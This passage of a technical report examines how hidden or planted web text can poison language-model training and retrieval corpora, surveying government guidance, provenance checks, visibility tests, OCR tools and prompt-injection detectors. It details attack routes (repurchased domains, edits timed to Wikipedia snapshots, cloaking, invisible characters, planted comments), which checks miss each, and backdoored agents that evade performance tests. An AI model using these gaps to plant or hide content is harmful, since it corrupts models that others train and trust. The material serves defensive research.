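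The guidance assigns duties to dataset publishers, dataset users and model developers. Publishers of curated lists should record what each address contained and revisit the pages, while users should reject anything that has changed. When publishers release a dataset, they should also certify, to the best of their ability, that it contains no malicious or inaccurate material. Developers of general-purpose models should certify that their training data contained no *known* compromised data, which a developer who has never looked for hidden text could do honestly. NSA and its partners admit that nobody can yet prescribe exact methods for filtering at this scale, and ask for evidence, such as test results, that a developer's filters work.

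Some of the advice now looks doubtful. NSA and its partners suggest adding more clean data so that it outnumbers a small number of poisoned examples and the model "forgets" them. Souly and colleagues' later results give little support to this defence, at least against simple backdoors. The guidance also treats sudden changes in a system's performance as a sign of an attack. The backdoored agents that Hu and colleagues trained would have shown no such change, since they did as well on standard tests as agents without the backdoor.

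The guidance does not list hidden page text among the risks, and its passage on crawled datasets does not mention it. The closest remark is about collections such as Wikipedia, where moderators may miss subtle edits, such as "hidden watermarks", that look valid to people but affect machines.

### NIST and OWASP

Vassilev and colleagues place data poisoning under supply-chain attacks in their chapter on generative AI. They reason that AI inherits the weaknesses of software and adds new dependencies, such as collected data and other people's models. In their example of poisoned web data, an attacker buys domains that appear in a published list of addresses, as in split-view poisoning. They recommend checking downloads against the publisher's hashes but warn that poisoned text in a large corpus may be very difficult to detect. They also suggest designing products on the assumption that the model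 is untrustworthy, so that a bad output can do less harm.

The taxonomy separates data poisoning, where an attacker controls training data, from indirect prompt injection, where an attacker controls material that a model reads while it works. This is a sensible division of effects, but someone who hides a line on a web page may be able to do both. If a security team assigned the two attacks to different staff, the page could be nobody's responsibility. The taxonomy's section on supply chains does not mention hidden page text.

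OWASP's supply-chain entry is mostly about models, add-ons and code from outside suppliers. It covers datasets in one short scenario, where an attacker poisons public data so that a model subtly favours certain companies. It does not discuss web crawling.

A separate OWASP entry, *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning*, describes split-view poisoning and frontrunning as exploiting "model training dynamics". This is misleading because both attacks exploit the way people collect data and would work the same way whatever happened in training. A developer who relied on the description might look for the problem in the training run, after the altered files had already arrived.

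Neither OWASP entry mentions text hidden on web pages. The poisoning entry recommends tracking where data came from and rigorously vetting data vendors, which works best when there is a vendor to question. Common Crawl can explain how it made its copies, but it has no contract with the owners of the two billion pages in a crawl and does not know what they chose to hide.

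## Provenance checks and what each can catch

Provenance is the record of where a piece of data came from, when someone collected it, and what they did to it. A provenance check compares the data with that record. It can show that a file has changed, that a website has a new owner, or that two visitors received different pages, but not that the original text was honest or that readers could see it. If a page contains a hidden sentence when a crawler first stores it, the record includes that sentence, and later checks will find the page unchanged.

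### Hashes of collected content

A cryptographic hash is a short code that software calculates from a file. With SHA-256, a common choice, the code has 256 bits, and changing a single letter of the file produces an unrelated code. When a dataset's maintainer collects an item, they publish its hash next to its web address. Someone who later downloads the item from that address calculates the hash of the downloaded copy and discards the copy if the two hashes differ.

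Carlini and colleagues proposed this check to stop split-view poisoning, where content changes between the maintainer's visit and a user's download. It catches every change, including harmless ones. They measured the resulting data loss on 3.3 million captioned images for which they had the original files from 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million of the images were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Enforcing the check would have discarded 62% of the images still available.

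A perceptual hash gives similar codes to pictures that look alike, so it tolerates resizing and recompression. COYO-700M includes such hashes. But an attacker can craft a harmful picture with the expected code, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent poisoning.

Web pages would probably fail an exact check even more often than images, because a new date or headline changes the file. A maintainer could hash the extracted text instead, which would ignore changes to the menus, but every user would need the same version of the extractor. Hashes suit stored archives and finished datasets much better, because those files should not change.

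Published hashes protect only people who check them. Two older datasets of face photographs already had hashes when Carlini and colleagues began their study, but of the six most popular download scripts they examined for each dataset, only one could verify them. The hashes also need to cover the images themselves. The maintainers of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, had published hashes of each web address and caption, which would have stayed valid whatever picture the address returned.

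### Signed manifests

Someone who can replace a dataset file may also be able to replace the list of hashes next to it. A digital signature guards against this. The publisher signs the list with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that it is the list the publisher signed. The signed list is called a manifest.

For a large dataset, the publisher can sign one hash that stands for all the documents. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) describes this method, called a Merkle tree, for a dataset of sound recordings. Software hashes each item with its label, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash, the root, remains. Any change to an item or label changes the root. The training software recalculates the root before it loads any data and stops if the result does not match the signed one.

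The tree also lets someone check a single document without downloading the rest. They need one neighbouring hash from each level, or about log₂ N hashes for N documents. For the 3.15 billion web documents in Olmo 3's finished corpus, that is 32 hashes, or about one kilobyte.

A publisher could still sign different versions for different users, or replace an old version later. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest making datasets' addresses, captions and hashes public, as browser makers already require for the certificates that identify websites. *Trustworthy AI LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI)* (2026) recommends entering a dataset's hashes, before training starts, in a log that allows additions but no changes, so that the developer cannot rewrite the record after something goes wrong.

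Hashing takes time at this scale. Gan and Ghodsi (2025) argue in *Sentry* that existing tools can add significant overhead for large datasets and models, and they present a system that hashes the data on graphics processors as it loads. Faster hashing does not change what the check can detect. In the pipeline described in *Poisoned Acoustics*, every stage signs its output before the next stage uses it. If the first stage takes in a page with white text on a white background, all the later signatures can be valid and the hidden text will still be in the corpus.

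### Domain ownership and registration history

To check a domain's history, a developer needs the date the crawler stored each page. Software then queries the domain name system to see whether the name still exists, and looks up its last purchase date in whois, the public registration records. If someone bought the name after the crawl, anything the site has served since the purchase may come from a new owner.

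Carlini and colleagues used this check to search for past attacks, and it raised three alarms, all harmless. With a tolerant image comparison, it flagged only one domain, which a speculator had bought. With exact hashes, it flagged two more because their registrations had lapsed for a time and their images had been re-encoded, but the original owners still held both.

The ownership test is essential because content changes are common. Five months after LAION-400M's release, 4.1 million of its 5.6 million domains had at least one changed image, so checking content alone would have flagged nearly three-quarters of them. Checking both content and ownership still misses sites that change hands without a new registration date and sites that an attacker breaks into.

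A corpus built from many crawls can contain pages from both before and after a domain was sold. If the corpus publisher kept capture times, a developer can remove only the pages captured after the sale. Without those times, the only safe choice is to drop the whole domain.

### Comparing copies of the same page

A developer can also compare a page's text across two crawls. Graf and colleagues propose this for comments, treating a page as riskier if users have added text since the previous crawl, but they did not test the idea. Most flagged pages would be harmless, because every active discussion gains comments between crawls. Many pages also have no earlier copy to compare, because Common Crawl collects only part of each site.

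The comparison might miss most hidden instructions. Nearly all the affected pages in Khodayari and colleagues' archive search already carried an instruction three months earlier, so both copies would have contained it. But that sample favoured long-lived instructions, and the share of newly planted ones that the comparison would miss is unknown.

The comparison is more promising when editors correct bad text quickly, as on Wikipedia. Carlini and colleagues propose two defenses against frontrunning, where an attacker edits an article just before the snapshot software copies it. The first is to copy articles in random order over 24 hours. Editors take 2.5 hours on average to find a bad edit, so an edit made at a random time would end up in the copy only about 10% of the time (2.5/24).

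In the second approach, Wikipedia would hold each copied article for a day and then apply any corrections that trusted editors had made in the meantime. Editors undo about half of bad edits within five minutes and 90% within a day, so the share of bad edits that remain would fall from about half to a tenth. The snapshot would come out a day late, and someone would have to decide which editors to trust.

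Both estimates come from records of past edits, and nobody has tested either defence on real snapshots. The defences would work less well on articles that few people watch, in small language editions, and against attackers who keep restoring an edit from new accounts.

A test for cloaking fetches the same page twice at about the same time, once under the crawler's name and network address and once through an ordinary browser on a home internet connection. Large differences in the text suggest that the server treats the two visitors differently. The test has to allow for harmless variation by country, device or login, and it fails if the server recognizes the second visitor as automated.

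Fetching every page twice would double the cost of a crawl, but checking a sample may be enough. If a site sends crawlers a false version of every page, comparing two fetches of a single page reveals it. If it does so for one page in a hundred, a developer has to compare about 300 randomly chosen pages for a 95% chance of finding at least one false version. No published study appears to have tested this method as a filter for a training corpus.

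### Trust scores for sources

A developer can score whole sites instead of checking individual pages, and take less text from sites with low scores. The score might depend on the site's age, its popularity, who can post there, and whether anyone has found planted text on it before. Carlini and colleagues are sceptical of such scores for general web crawls, where they consider any choice of trusted domains "ad-hoc at best". One reason is that a legitimate page may change by any amount.

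Graf and colleagues suggest a narrower score. Their "provenance-aware filtering" would flag or down-weight pages where people can comment without an account. This would affect only about 0.8% of crawled pages if, as their figures suggest, 3.4% have comments and 23% of those are open to anyone.

Graf and colleagues also propose that extractors handle comments separately, either removing them or filtering them more strictly, which would preserve the article above them. Trafilatura and Resiliparse already have a setting for readers' comments, so a developer could try part of this today. However, it would lose useful discussions, which are the main content on some forums. Graf and colleagues tested neither proposal.

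A score based on who can post does not catch text that a site's owner hid, which is the usual case for planted instructions. Filtering by popularity might help a little, since such instructions are less common on the most popular domains. But it would also remove legitimate small sites, and the loss would probably be worst in languages with little text online. Graf and colleagues warn that models in these languages may already be easier to poison, because it takes less planted text to make up a large share of what is available.

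### Transformation records and bills of materials

A transformation record describes what happened to each document between the crawl and the finished corpus. A full record would give:

- the page's address, its capture time and the WARC file that holds it
- the extractor, with its version and settings
- the score from each filter
- the addresses of any duplicates that the pipeline removed
- the model and instructions behind any rewriting

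These details help trace how a sentence got into the corpus. Whether Resiliparse keeps alt text seems to depend on the version and settings, so knowing only that it was used would not show whether a dataset contains hidden image descriptions. The removed duplicates matter because the surviving copy may have come from a different site than the one under suspicion. If a model rewrote the page, a search for the original sentence may find nothing, and only the recorded address connects the rewritten text to the original page.

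A bill of materials gives less detail about each ingredient but covers the whole product. For a model, it would list the datasets used, with their versions and publishers. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software, can describe datasets. *TAIBOM* (2025) assessed how well they would help in a case of data poisoning. It found that SPDX can store checksums, which are codes calculated from files, but has no structured way to record dataset versions or how one dataset came from another. CycloneDX can list each revision as a separate component but has no systematic way to connect datasets to particular models. *TAIBOM* proposes its own format as a remedy, so its assessment may be biased toward finding gaps. Later revisions of the standards may also have closed some of them.

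There appear to be no published figures on how many dataset publishers sign their files, check domain histories or issue bills of materials. Simpler documentation is often missing. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) cites a survey of Hugging Face, the largest host of open models, in which only 44.2% of models had a model card, a page describing the model and its training. Model cards also do not track dataset versions, according to *TAIBOM*.

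### Content credentials

The checks so far rely on records that crawlers or publishers make. With content credentials, the original author or site supplies the record. The main standard comes from C2PA, an industry coalition that first developed it for pictures and video. Software attaches a manifest to the file. The manifest contains statements about the file's origin, a hash that ties the manifest to the content, and a signature. According to C2PA's *Content Credentials*, decisions about trust depend on the signer's identity.

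Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* describes the three ways to attach a manifest to text under version 2.4 of the specification. (Encypher sells related services and wrote the text part of the specification.) An HTML page can carry the manifest in a script element or link to a separate file that contains it. Source code and similar files can carry it in a comment. For plain text, software converts the manifest into invisible characters and adds them to the end of the text.

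All three methods put the manifest where readers of the text do not normally see it, so content credentials are also hidden content. The plain-text method uses Unicode's 256 variation selectors, one for each possible byte value. These characters normally choose between two forms of the character before them. Constable and Hadley (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a background document for the committee that maintains Unicode, object that this use breaks the standard's rules for variation selectors. According to *Crate c2pa_unstructured_text*, the documentation of another implementation, the specification reserves the method for cases where no other is feasible.

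A filter that removes invisible characters to stop hidden messages will also remove provenance credentials stored in those characters. Extractors usually drop credentials stored in HTML, since they skip scripts and links to other files. A crawler's operator therefore has to check credentials while the original HTML is still available and keep the result in the document's record.

Credentials also do little against a page owner who hides text. When the manifest is in a script element, Encypher's software leaves only that element out of the hash, so the signature covers the rest of the file, including any hidden text. In the earlier Harbour Hotel example, the owner could sign the page with the false white sentence in it. The credential would be valid and would correctly identify the hotel as the source. That could help someone assign blame later, but a filter that trusted signed pages would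 let the sentence in.

There appears to be no published count of web pages with C2PA credentials for their text. A developer who accepted only signed pages today would presumably exclude nearly all of the web.

### Six cases

The table shows how well each check catches six ways that bad text or images can get into a dataset. "Yes" means the check suits the case and should normally flag it. "Partly" means it does so only under certain conditions. In the third case, the owner hid the text before the first crawl, and in the fifth, the comment was already on the page when the crawler arrived.

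| Check | Repurchased domain | Edit timed to a snapshot | Text hidden by the original owner | Page served only to crawlers | Planted comment | Dataset file altered after release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content hashes | Partly | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Signed manifest | Partly | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Domain history | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| Comparison across crawls | Partly | Partly | No | No | Partly | No |
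| Comparison across network identities | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Source trust score | No | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Transformation records | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Bill of materials | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Content credentials | Partly | No | No | No | No | No |

**Repurchased domain.** When a domain is sold, hashes and signed manifests protect people who download from an old list of addresses, because the new owner's files will not match the recorded hashes. A new crawl isn't protected, because it hashes whatever the new owner serves. Comparing crawls reveals a complete rewrite, but if the buyer keeps the old articles and adds one paragraph, the change is no larger than an ordinary update. A trust score can make matters worse, since the domain keeps the reputation its former owner earned. Credentials help only if the former owner signed the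 pages and the developer notices that the signature is missing.

**Edit timed to a snapshot.** Hash checks miss this edit because the snapshot already contains it when the publisher calculates the hashes. Trust scores and ownership checks are also unlikely to catch it on Wikipedia, which would score highly on almost any measure of trust and has not changed its address or owner. Comparing the snapshot with a later copy can reveal the edit, because editors will probably have removed it by then, but people may already have downloaded the snapshot.

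When a page's original owner hid the text, the page has not changed since collection, the owner is the rightful one, and crawlers and browsers receive the same file. A trust score may exclude the site for another reason, such as low popularity, but would let through the same text on a well-regarded site. Catching this case reliably requires testing whether people can see the text.

When a site serves a false version of a page only to crawlers, the crawler stores and hashes that version. It may receive the same version on every visit, in which case comparing crawls won't reveal the difference. Content credentials don't reveal it either, because the site owner can sign both versions. A trust score helps only if the site already has a poor reputation.

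Comparing crawls of a page flags a planted comment if an earlier copy lacks it, but also flags every legitimate comment posted since. A score that penalizes open comment forms flags the page whether or not anyone has abused the form. Signing pages doesn't catch the planted comment, because the site's software has to sign the page again after each new comment, including the planted one.

A plain hash can reveal that a dataset file was altered after release if users get the hash from somewhere the attacker does not control. If the hash is stored next to the file, someone who takes over the publisher's account can replace both. A checksum in a bill of materials has the same weakness. A signed list of hashes is harder to forge because the attacker cannot sign a new list without the private key. Transformation records allow someone to repeat the processing and compare the result with the released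 file, which is slow but does not depend on a published hash. Content credentials do not help because extraction has normally removed them from the documents.

Using several checks together would cover most of the columns but would not improve coverage of the third. A dataset could pass every check, except perhaps a trust score, and still contain text that its readers never saw.

### Tracing after discovery

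An investigator can trace a known bad page through these records in four steps. First, the archive's index shows when the crawler stored the page. Second, if a dataset keeps addresses and capture times, the investigator can search it for those captures. Third, a bill of materials or similar record shows which models used the dataset. Last, the developer's records show whether a particular model trained on that document.

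The last step matters because a dataset usually contains more than a model is trained on. For example, a bad page in Olmo 3's deduplicated web pool had about a one-in-three chance of reaching the finished corpus. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a scheme that uses provenance records to establish which datasets were eligible for training and cryptographic proofs to establish which batches the developer used.

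Searching by address misses copies of the text on other sites, so the investigator also has to search for the wording. Once the investigator has traced the affected documents, the developer can leave them out of the next model's training data, test the current model for the planted behaviour, and warn companies that have built on it.

Tracing a trained model's strange answer back to its sources is much harder, because many documents may have contributed to it and *Winter Soldier* showed that the answer need not appear in any of them.

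### What disclosure laws require

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must include. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but developers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply for those models. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher.

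Developers must name their crawlers, give the collection period, and list the top 10% of the domains they crawled, ranked by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized companies need to list only the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers must also name each public dataset that makes up more than 3% of their public data of that type. They do not have to list page addresses or individual works. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens.

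Compliance began slowly. By 12 January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues had found five summaries, none from a major developer. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, where two of them work, reported more summaries when enforcement started, in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. Its staff found some, including those from Google, Anthropic and Mistral, only by chance. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists models for which they found no summary, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Terra, though some of these summaries may exist but be hard to find.

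California passed a comparable law, AB 2013, in 2024. It requires developers to provide a high-level summary of their datasets, including the sources or owners, but not a list of pages.

The European summary would help an investigator most with public datasets. If a developer names FineWeb, anyone can search it for a bad page. If the developer names only a Common Crawl snapshot, the investigator can confirm that the page was in the snapshot but not that it passed the developer's filters. The template requires only a general account of how the developer selected part of a dataset, and the list of domains leaves out pages that came through Common Crawl.

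The summary is much less useful for pages that the developer's own crawler collected. If the crawler covered 20 million domains, the summary would list only 2 million of them and leave out most small sites. A listing shows only that the developer used something from the domain, not which pages it used or when the crawler stored them. The mandatory part of the summary doesn't cover material that a model retrieves while answering, unless the model also learns from it.

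Tracing from one model to another works better. A company that modifies an existing model must name the original and link to its summary if one is available, so an investigator who knows that a model is affected can look for others built on it.

These limits partly reflect the law's purpose, which is mainly to help people enforce copyright, privacy and similar rights. The template has questions on how developers respect copyright owners' objections and remove illegal content, but none on planted or hidden text. The Commission recommends that developers tell rightsholders, on request, whether they used protected content from a domain that is not on the list. Someone investigating a poisoned site would need a similar lookup, but this one is voluntary and meant for people with a legitimate interest, such as copyright owners.

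## Comparing a page's source with what people see

Provenance checks miss a sentence that a page's owner hid before the first crawl, because the page has not changed since. To catch it, software has to load the page in a browser, work out which words a person could see, and compare them with the words the text extractor kept. Any extracted passage that is not visible on the page is hidden text that would enter the corpus. The comparison can skip text the extractor has already dropped, such as HTML comments.

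### Testing whether text is visible

The browser's innerText property gives a rough version of the visible text, but it includes white letters on a white background. A fuller check examines the text piece by piece. The table lists the tests that Khodayari and colleagues applied to planted instructions, from those that need only the style rules to those that need the finished page.

| Test | Text counts as hidden if | Ordinary text that may also fail |
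|---|---|---|
| Display | A style rule stops the browser from showing it | Closed menus, collapsed answers |
| Size | The element or its letters measure 1 pixel or less, or a rule clips it | Labels for screen readers |
| Contrast | Its contrast ratio with the background is below 4.5, or it is fully transparent | Pale grey captions |
| Position | It lies outside the visible part of the window | Text further down a long page |
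| Covering | Another element lies on top of it | An article under a cookie notice |

The display test comes first because an element the browser leaves out has no size or position to measure. For the contrast test, software calculates (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05), where L₁ and L₂ are the brightness of the lighter and darker colours on a scale from 0 to 1. The result is 21 for black on white and 1 for white on white. For the covering test, software picks a point inside the text and checks which element is on top there.

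A developer can avoid some of the mistakes in the last column by scrolling through the page and closing cookie notices before testing. Lowering the contrast threshold would avoid flagging pale captions, but it would also miss text that few people notice. The developer could also flag text only if it fails two tests. This would still catch many current cases, since the most common combination Khodayari and colleagues saw was tiny letters, low contrast and a covering element. But someone who knew the rule could avoid detection by using only one method to hide text.

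### Invisible characters

Tests on page elements miss zero-width characters inside visible words, so software has to clean both versions of the text before comparing them. Deleting these characters from "Sale" on the military-glasses page, for example, lets a phrase search find the word.

Unicode's standard ways to normalize text are only a partial solution. The NFKC form turns variants such as full-width letters into ordinary ones, but it leaves zero-width spaces in place and does not turn a Cyrillic "а" into the Latin letter that looks the same. Lookalikes need a separate conversion table. Because that conversion would garble real Russian text, a developer should search the converted copy but keep the original.

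Persian, several Indian languages and many emoji rely on invisible characters, so deleting all of these characters would damage legitimate text. A safer approach is to check the neighbouring characters first. Software then keeps a joiner between two Persian letters, but removes and records a joiner between two English letters or a long run of invisible characters anywhere. It records what it removes because a long run may be a hidden message or a C2PA credential.

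### Reading the page as an image

There are so many ways to hide text that any list of tests may be incomplete. Murray (2025), in *PhantomLint*, avoids such a list by using optical character recognition (OCR), in which software reads words from a picture. His tool, which handles web pages and PDFs, works in four steps:

1. It searches each block of text for wording similar to ten typical phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions or praise a job candidate.
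2. For each match, it renders the page and cuts out the small rectangle where the block should appear.
3. It runs OCR on that rectangle and lists the words in the block that the picture lacks.
4. It raises an alarm if the missing words overlap with the suspicious phrase.

The rectangle has to be small because an article about hidden commands may openly display the same words elsewhere on the page. OCR can also detect text that people can't see. The software Murray used could read letters one shade away from a white background, a contrast ratio of about 1.01, so his tool blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR.

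Murray's tool found the hidden command in all 26 documents he made for testing and in all 113 real documents he collected, 24 of which were web pages. It flagged none of six documents with visible commands. The perfect score is partly due to how he chose the sample, since he found most of the documents by searching Google for known phrases, some nearly identical to those on the tool's list. The sample of web pages is also small, so even with no misses in 24, the true miss rate on similar pages could be as high as about 12%.

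Murray tested the tool for false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by a machine-learning conference. It wrongly flagged three, or 0.092%, each time because OCR had misread text next to a suspicious phrase. Two of the three involved non-English letters, so the rate may be higher in other languages. The papers were PDFs, and the rate could also differ on web pages because of their animations and pop-ups.

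Because OCR reads what the browser draws, it can also expose a font that draws something other than the stored characters. Murray tested this with a font in which every character is blank. His tool would probably never run OCR on LayerX's page, because nothing in the page's stored text resembles a command. Running OCR on the whole page would reveal that the large green letters match nothing in the source, but this check would also flag every photograph with words in it.

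The phrase search misses hidden praise for a product, which is a more serious drawback for training data. To catch it, a developer would have to drop the first step and run OCR on every block of text.

### What the comparison misses

Cloaking defeats the comparison if the server recognizes the checker. The server can send the crawler and the checker the same false page, with the planted text visible, and send people a different one. The extracted text then matches the text visible to the checker. Checking pages by hand in an ordinary browser, as Khodayari and colleagues did, is practical only for small numbers of pages.

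Loading a page in a browser without clicking or scrolling gives wrong results for text that depends on a visitor's actions. An answer that opens with a click appears to be hidden, and a paragraph that a script removes when someone starts to scroll appears to be visible. Software can click and scroll, but it cannot try every combination of actions on every page.

The live page may have changed by the time someone checks a stored copy, so the comparison is best run during the crawl, while the style files still match the HTML.

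The comparison does not test whether text is true. It does not flag a false claim in an ordinary paragraph, and it usually does not flag the small grey footer notices that Koide and colleagues describe, which people could read but rarely do.

### The cost of rendering

Khodayari and colleagues waited 30 seconds for each page's scripts. At that rate, rendering all 1.2 billion pages in their Common Crawl sample would take 10 million browser-hours, or about six weeks with ten thousand browsers running day and night, and the sample is only half of one crawl. A waiting browser is mostly idle, so one machine can run many at once. A shorter wait would save time but miss slow scripts. OCR is even slower. Murray's tool averaged 44 seconds per document on a laptop for his real examples and 68 seconds for the longer conference papers.

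Screening that takes little compute therefore has to come before rendering. Khodayari and colleagues' phrase search reduced the 1.2 billion pages to 20,350, which a single browser could render in about 170 hours. This reduction depends on knowing which phrases to search for.

Sampling works without a list of phrases. Pages built from one template usually share their style rules, so a paragraph that is white on one page is probably white on the others. If a visibility check could use Ma and colleagues' template shortcut, it would render only 0.4% of the 1.2 billion pages, or about 4.8 million, which would take 40,000 browser-hours. The share of pages to render would be larger within a single crawl, where each template has fewer pages. The shortcut would miss a sentence that someone hid on one page with a style used only there.

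### False alarms among rare pages

Pages with confirmed instructions are so rare that even a very accurate screen produces mostly false alarms. Let π be the share of pages that contain a planted instruction, r the share of those that the screen catches, and f the share of harmless pages that it wrongly flags. The share of flagged pages that really contain an instruction is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

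Khodayari and colleagues confirmed instructions on 9,676 of 1.2 billion pages, so π, the share of pages with instructions, is about 8 in a million. If a screen caught all of these pages and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, close to the rate Murray measured on PDFs, it would raise about 1.2 million false alarms. Only 0.8% of the flagged pages would be real cases.

A second check would then have to clear more than 99% of the false alarms for even half of the remaining pages to be real cases. Rendering suits this stage because it would take about 10,000 browser-hours for the 1.2 million flagged pages, a thousandth of the time needed to render everything. It also tests whether readers can see the text, so it would clear a visible tutorial on prompt injection that two programs checking only the wording would both be likely to flag by mistake.

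The figure of 8 in a million is a lower bound. If the true figure were ten times higher, about 7.5% of the flagged pages would be real cases, and there would still be more than twelve false alarms for each real one. The number of false alarms would hardly change, because it depends almost entirely on the number of harmless pages.

### How accurate current detectors are

Most published detectors judge whether text looks like a planted instruction, not whether it is hidden. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent test in *BrowseSafe++*. They started with pages that the AI search company Perplexity's browser agent had read over about a year. A classifier and a pattern search picked out 1.09 million distinct suspicious pages, and three language models voted on each. Only 5.3% received enough votes to count as injections.

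The researchers rewrote the pages to protect privacy and made a clean copy of each. They tested detectors on 9,175 pairs. They also trained two small detectors, called BrowseSafe-Guard, to score the version of a page with planted content higher than its clean copy. This discourages a detector from relying on a page's topic or layout.

In the table, the shares of injections caught are calculated from the reported accuracy and false-positive rates. The last column is the false-positive rate multiplied by the 1.2 billion pages.

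| Detector and input | Injections caught | Clean pages wrongly flagged | False alarms in 1.2 billion pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard, HTML | About 98% | 1.35% | 16 million |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, Markdown | About 94% | 7.40% | 89 million |
| Claude Opus 5.5, HTML | About 80% | 4.03% | 48 million |
| GPT-6 Astra, HTML | About 97% | 14.32% | 172 million |

Markdown is plain text with light formatting marks, and it is closer than HTML to what a corpus stores. BrowseSafe-Guard made more errors on Markdown than on HTML, even though the planted words were the same.

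At $0.18 per 1,000 pages, running BrowseSafe-Guard on 1.2 billion pages would cost roughly $216,000. The large commercial models, at $18.95 to $180.61 per 1,000, would cost between $23 million and $217 million. The last column is only a rough projection, because the clean pages are rewritten copies of pages that once held an injection, not a random sample of the web.

These rates also apply to visible text. Chen and colleagues required each injection to appear in a screenshot and moved it elsewhere on the page if it did not. Most of these researchers work for Perplexity, and the group trained BrowseSafe-Guard on pages from the same collection as the test pages.

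Training a detector on texts similar to a benchmark's can inflate its score considerably. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, compared fifteen released detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 1% of harmless texts. PIGuard, whose training data included 1,116 texts from the BIPIA benchmark, caught 95.1% of the injections in BIPIA but only 2.1% of those in another benchmark, AgentDojo. Even the 1% error rate that Liu allowed would mean 12 million false alarms in the Common Crawl sample.

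At their default thresholds, the detectors wrongly flagged between 0.1% and 99.9% of 7,504 harmless passages from emails, software documentation and FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages. PIGuard wrongly flagged 24.6% of the software documentation with its HTML tags and 5.6% without them, whereas BrowseSafe-Guard did best on HTML. A developer therefore has to test a detector on text in the format it will receive in the pipeline.

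Detectors are weakest where the text contains no obvious command. Most detectors in Liu's breakdown by attack type caught at most 20% of BIPIA's instructions to do a harmless, unrelated task. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), text detectors caught between 0% and 8% of several kinds of planted text, including some without explicit instructions. Hidden claims about a product would presumably be at least as hard to catch, because they are worded like ordinary sentences.

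Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) ran the best test of whether evidence of hiding improves detection. For *CrackedPDFs*, they generated 29,322 PDFs, a third with hidden commands, and trained a detector on both the words and how each file placed and drew them. On 973 files with hidden commands and 973 harmless counterparts, it was right 95.9% of the time. Prompt Guard, a Meta detector that received only the extracted text, missed many of the commands, but detectors that received only the layout information also did poorly. The files were artificial single pages, and Thienpreecha and Subramanian do not claim that the result would hold for real documents. Still, the result supports checking PDFs before extracting their text, while both kinds of evidence are available.

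### What search engines learned

Search engines faced hidden text long before language models did. Site owners filled pages with keywords in the same colour as the background so that the pages would match more searches. Google's spam policies now prohibit hiding text to manipulate rankings, but allow it for other purposes, such as collapsed sections, tabs and labels for screen readers. Research on hidden text and language models draws on some of this older work. Khodayari and colleagues cite Google's policy and a 2006 study of spam pages as the basis for their test for tiny letters. Murray traces his comparison to a 2017 system by Duan, Wang and Lee, which detected cloaking by comparing a crawler's copy of a page with the one a user's browser received.

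Search companies have two advantages that most corpus developers lack. Google's crawler already renders pages in a version of Chrome, so it has the layout that visibility tests need. Search companies can also punish a site by ranking it lower or removing it, which matters to owners who want visitors. An AI search product could do the same, but this would do little to deter an owner who hid an instruction to keep AI companies away, because that owner wants to be excluded.

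### What to do with flagged text

An operator can delete the hidden element, keep it with a label, drop the whole page, or take less text from the site.

Deleting hidden text removes a planted sentence and keeps the article around it. When the check is wrong, deletion may remove the most useful text on the page, such as a collapsed answer. This loss usually matters little in a training corpus because other pages are likely to contain similar information, but in a retrieval corpus the deleted text may be the only answer to a user's question.

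The operator can store a label with a hidden passage, saying that readers could not see it, and give the model both the label and the text. Khodayari and colleagues' results for HTML suggest that models can use signs that text is hidden, though the experiment did not test labels on plain text. A page's author could write a fake label. Koide and colleagues address a similar problem by enclosing page text in markers with unpredictable identifiers, which an author cannot copy in advance. In training, the label should go in the document's record, because the model would learn to predict a label in the text like any other words.

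A developer of a training corpus could drop every flagged page without a second check. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, this would remove one harmless page in a thousand, and the filters behind Olmo 3 removed a far larger share of its documents. The 1.2 million false alarms are a problem mainly for an operator who has to review each flagged page, or who accuses or penalizes its owner.

This reasoning fails if the errors are mostly in one group of pages, such as those in a language that OCR reads badly. It also assumes that the screening checks the wording of hidden text, because a visibility test alone would flag every closed menu.

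Taking less text from a site is appropriate when the evidence is weak, for instance when several of its pages fail only the contrast test. It offers little protection against a determined attacker, who could plant more documents.

How to handle hidden text depends on how the data will be used. For training, the risk of losing good text is small enough to justify deleting elements that clearly fail the visibility tests and dropping pages where the hidden text also contains a command. For retrieval, it makes more sense to keep collapsed sections, label uncertain passages, and delete only text that a reader has no way to reveal.

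### Comments in plain view

Visibility tests don't catch a planted comment below an article, because everyone can see it. For this case, Graf and colleagues propose comment-aware extraction, which would remove comments or filter them separately, for example by quality or age. At present, a comment shares the score of the article above it, but with a separate filter it would have to pass on its own. Comments have to be separated during extraction, because plain text seldom shows where the article ends and the comments begin.

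The comments may be fairly easy to find, because 85.2% of the pages with comments that Graf and colleagues identified run on WordPress, a widely used publishing system. If an extractor removed all WordPress comments and no others, and the others survived at the average rate, the inclusion probability would fall from 0.13% to about 0.02%. Getting 250 documents into the corpus would then take about 1.3 million attempts instead of 190,000. The benefit would shrink once people who plant comments moved to other systems.

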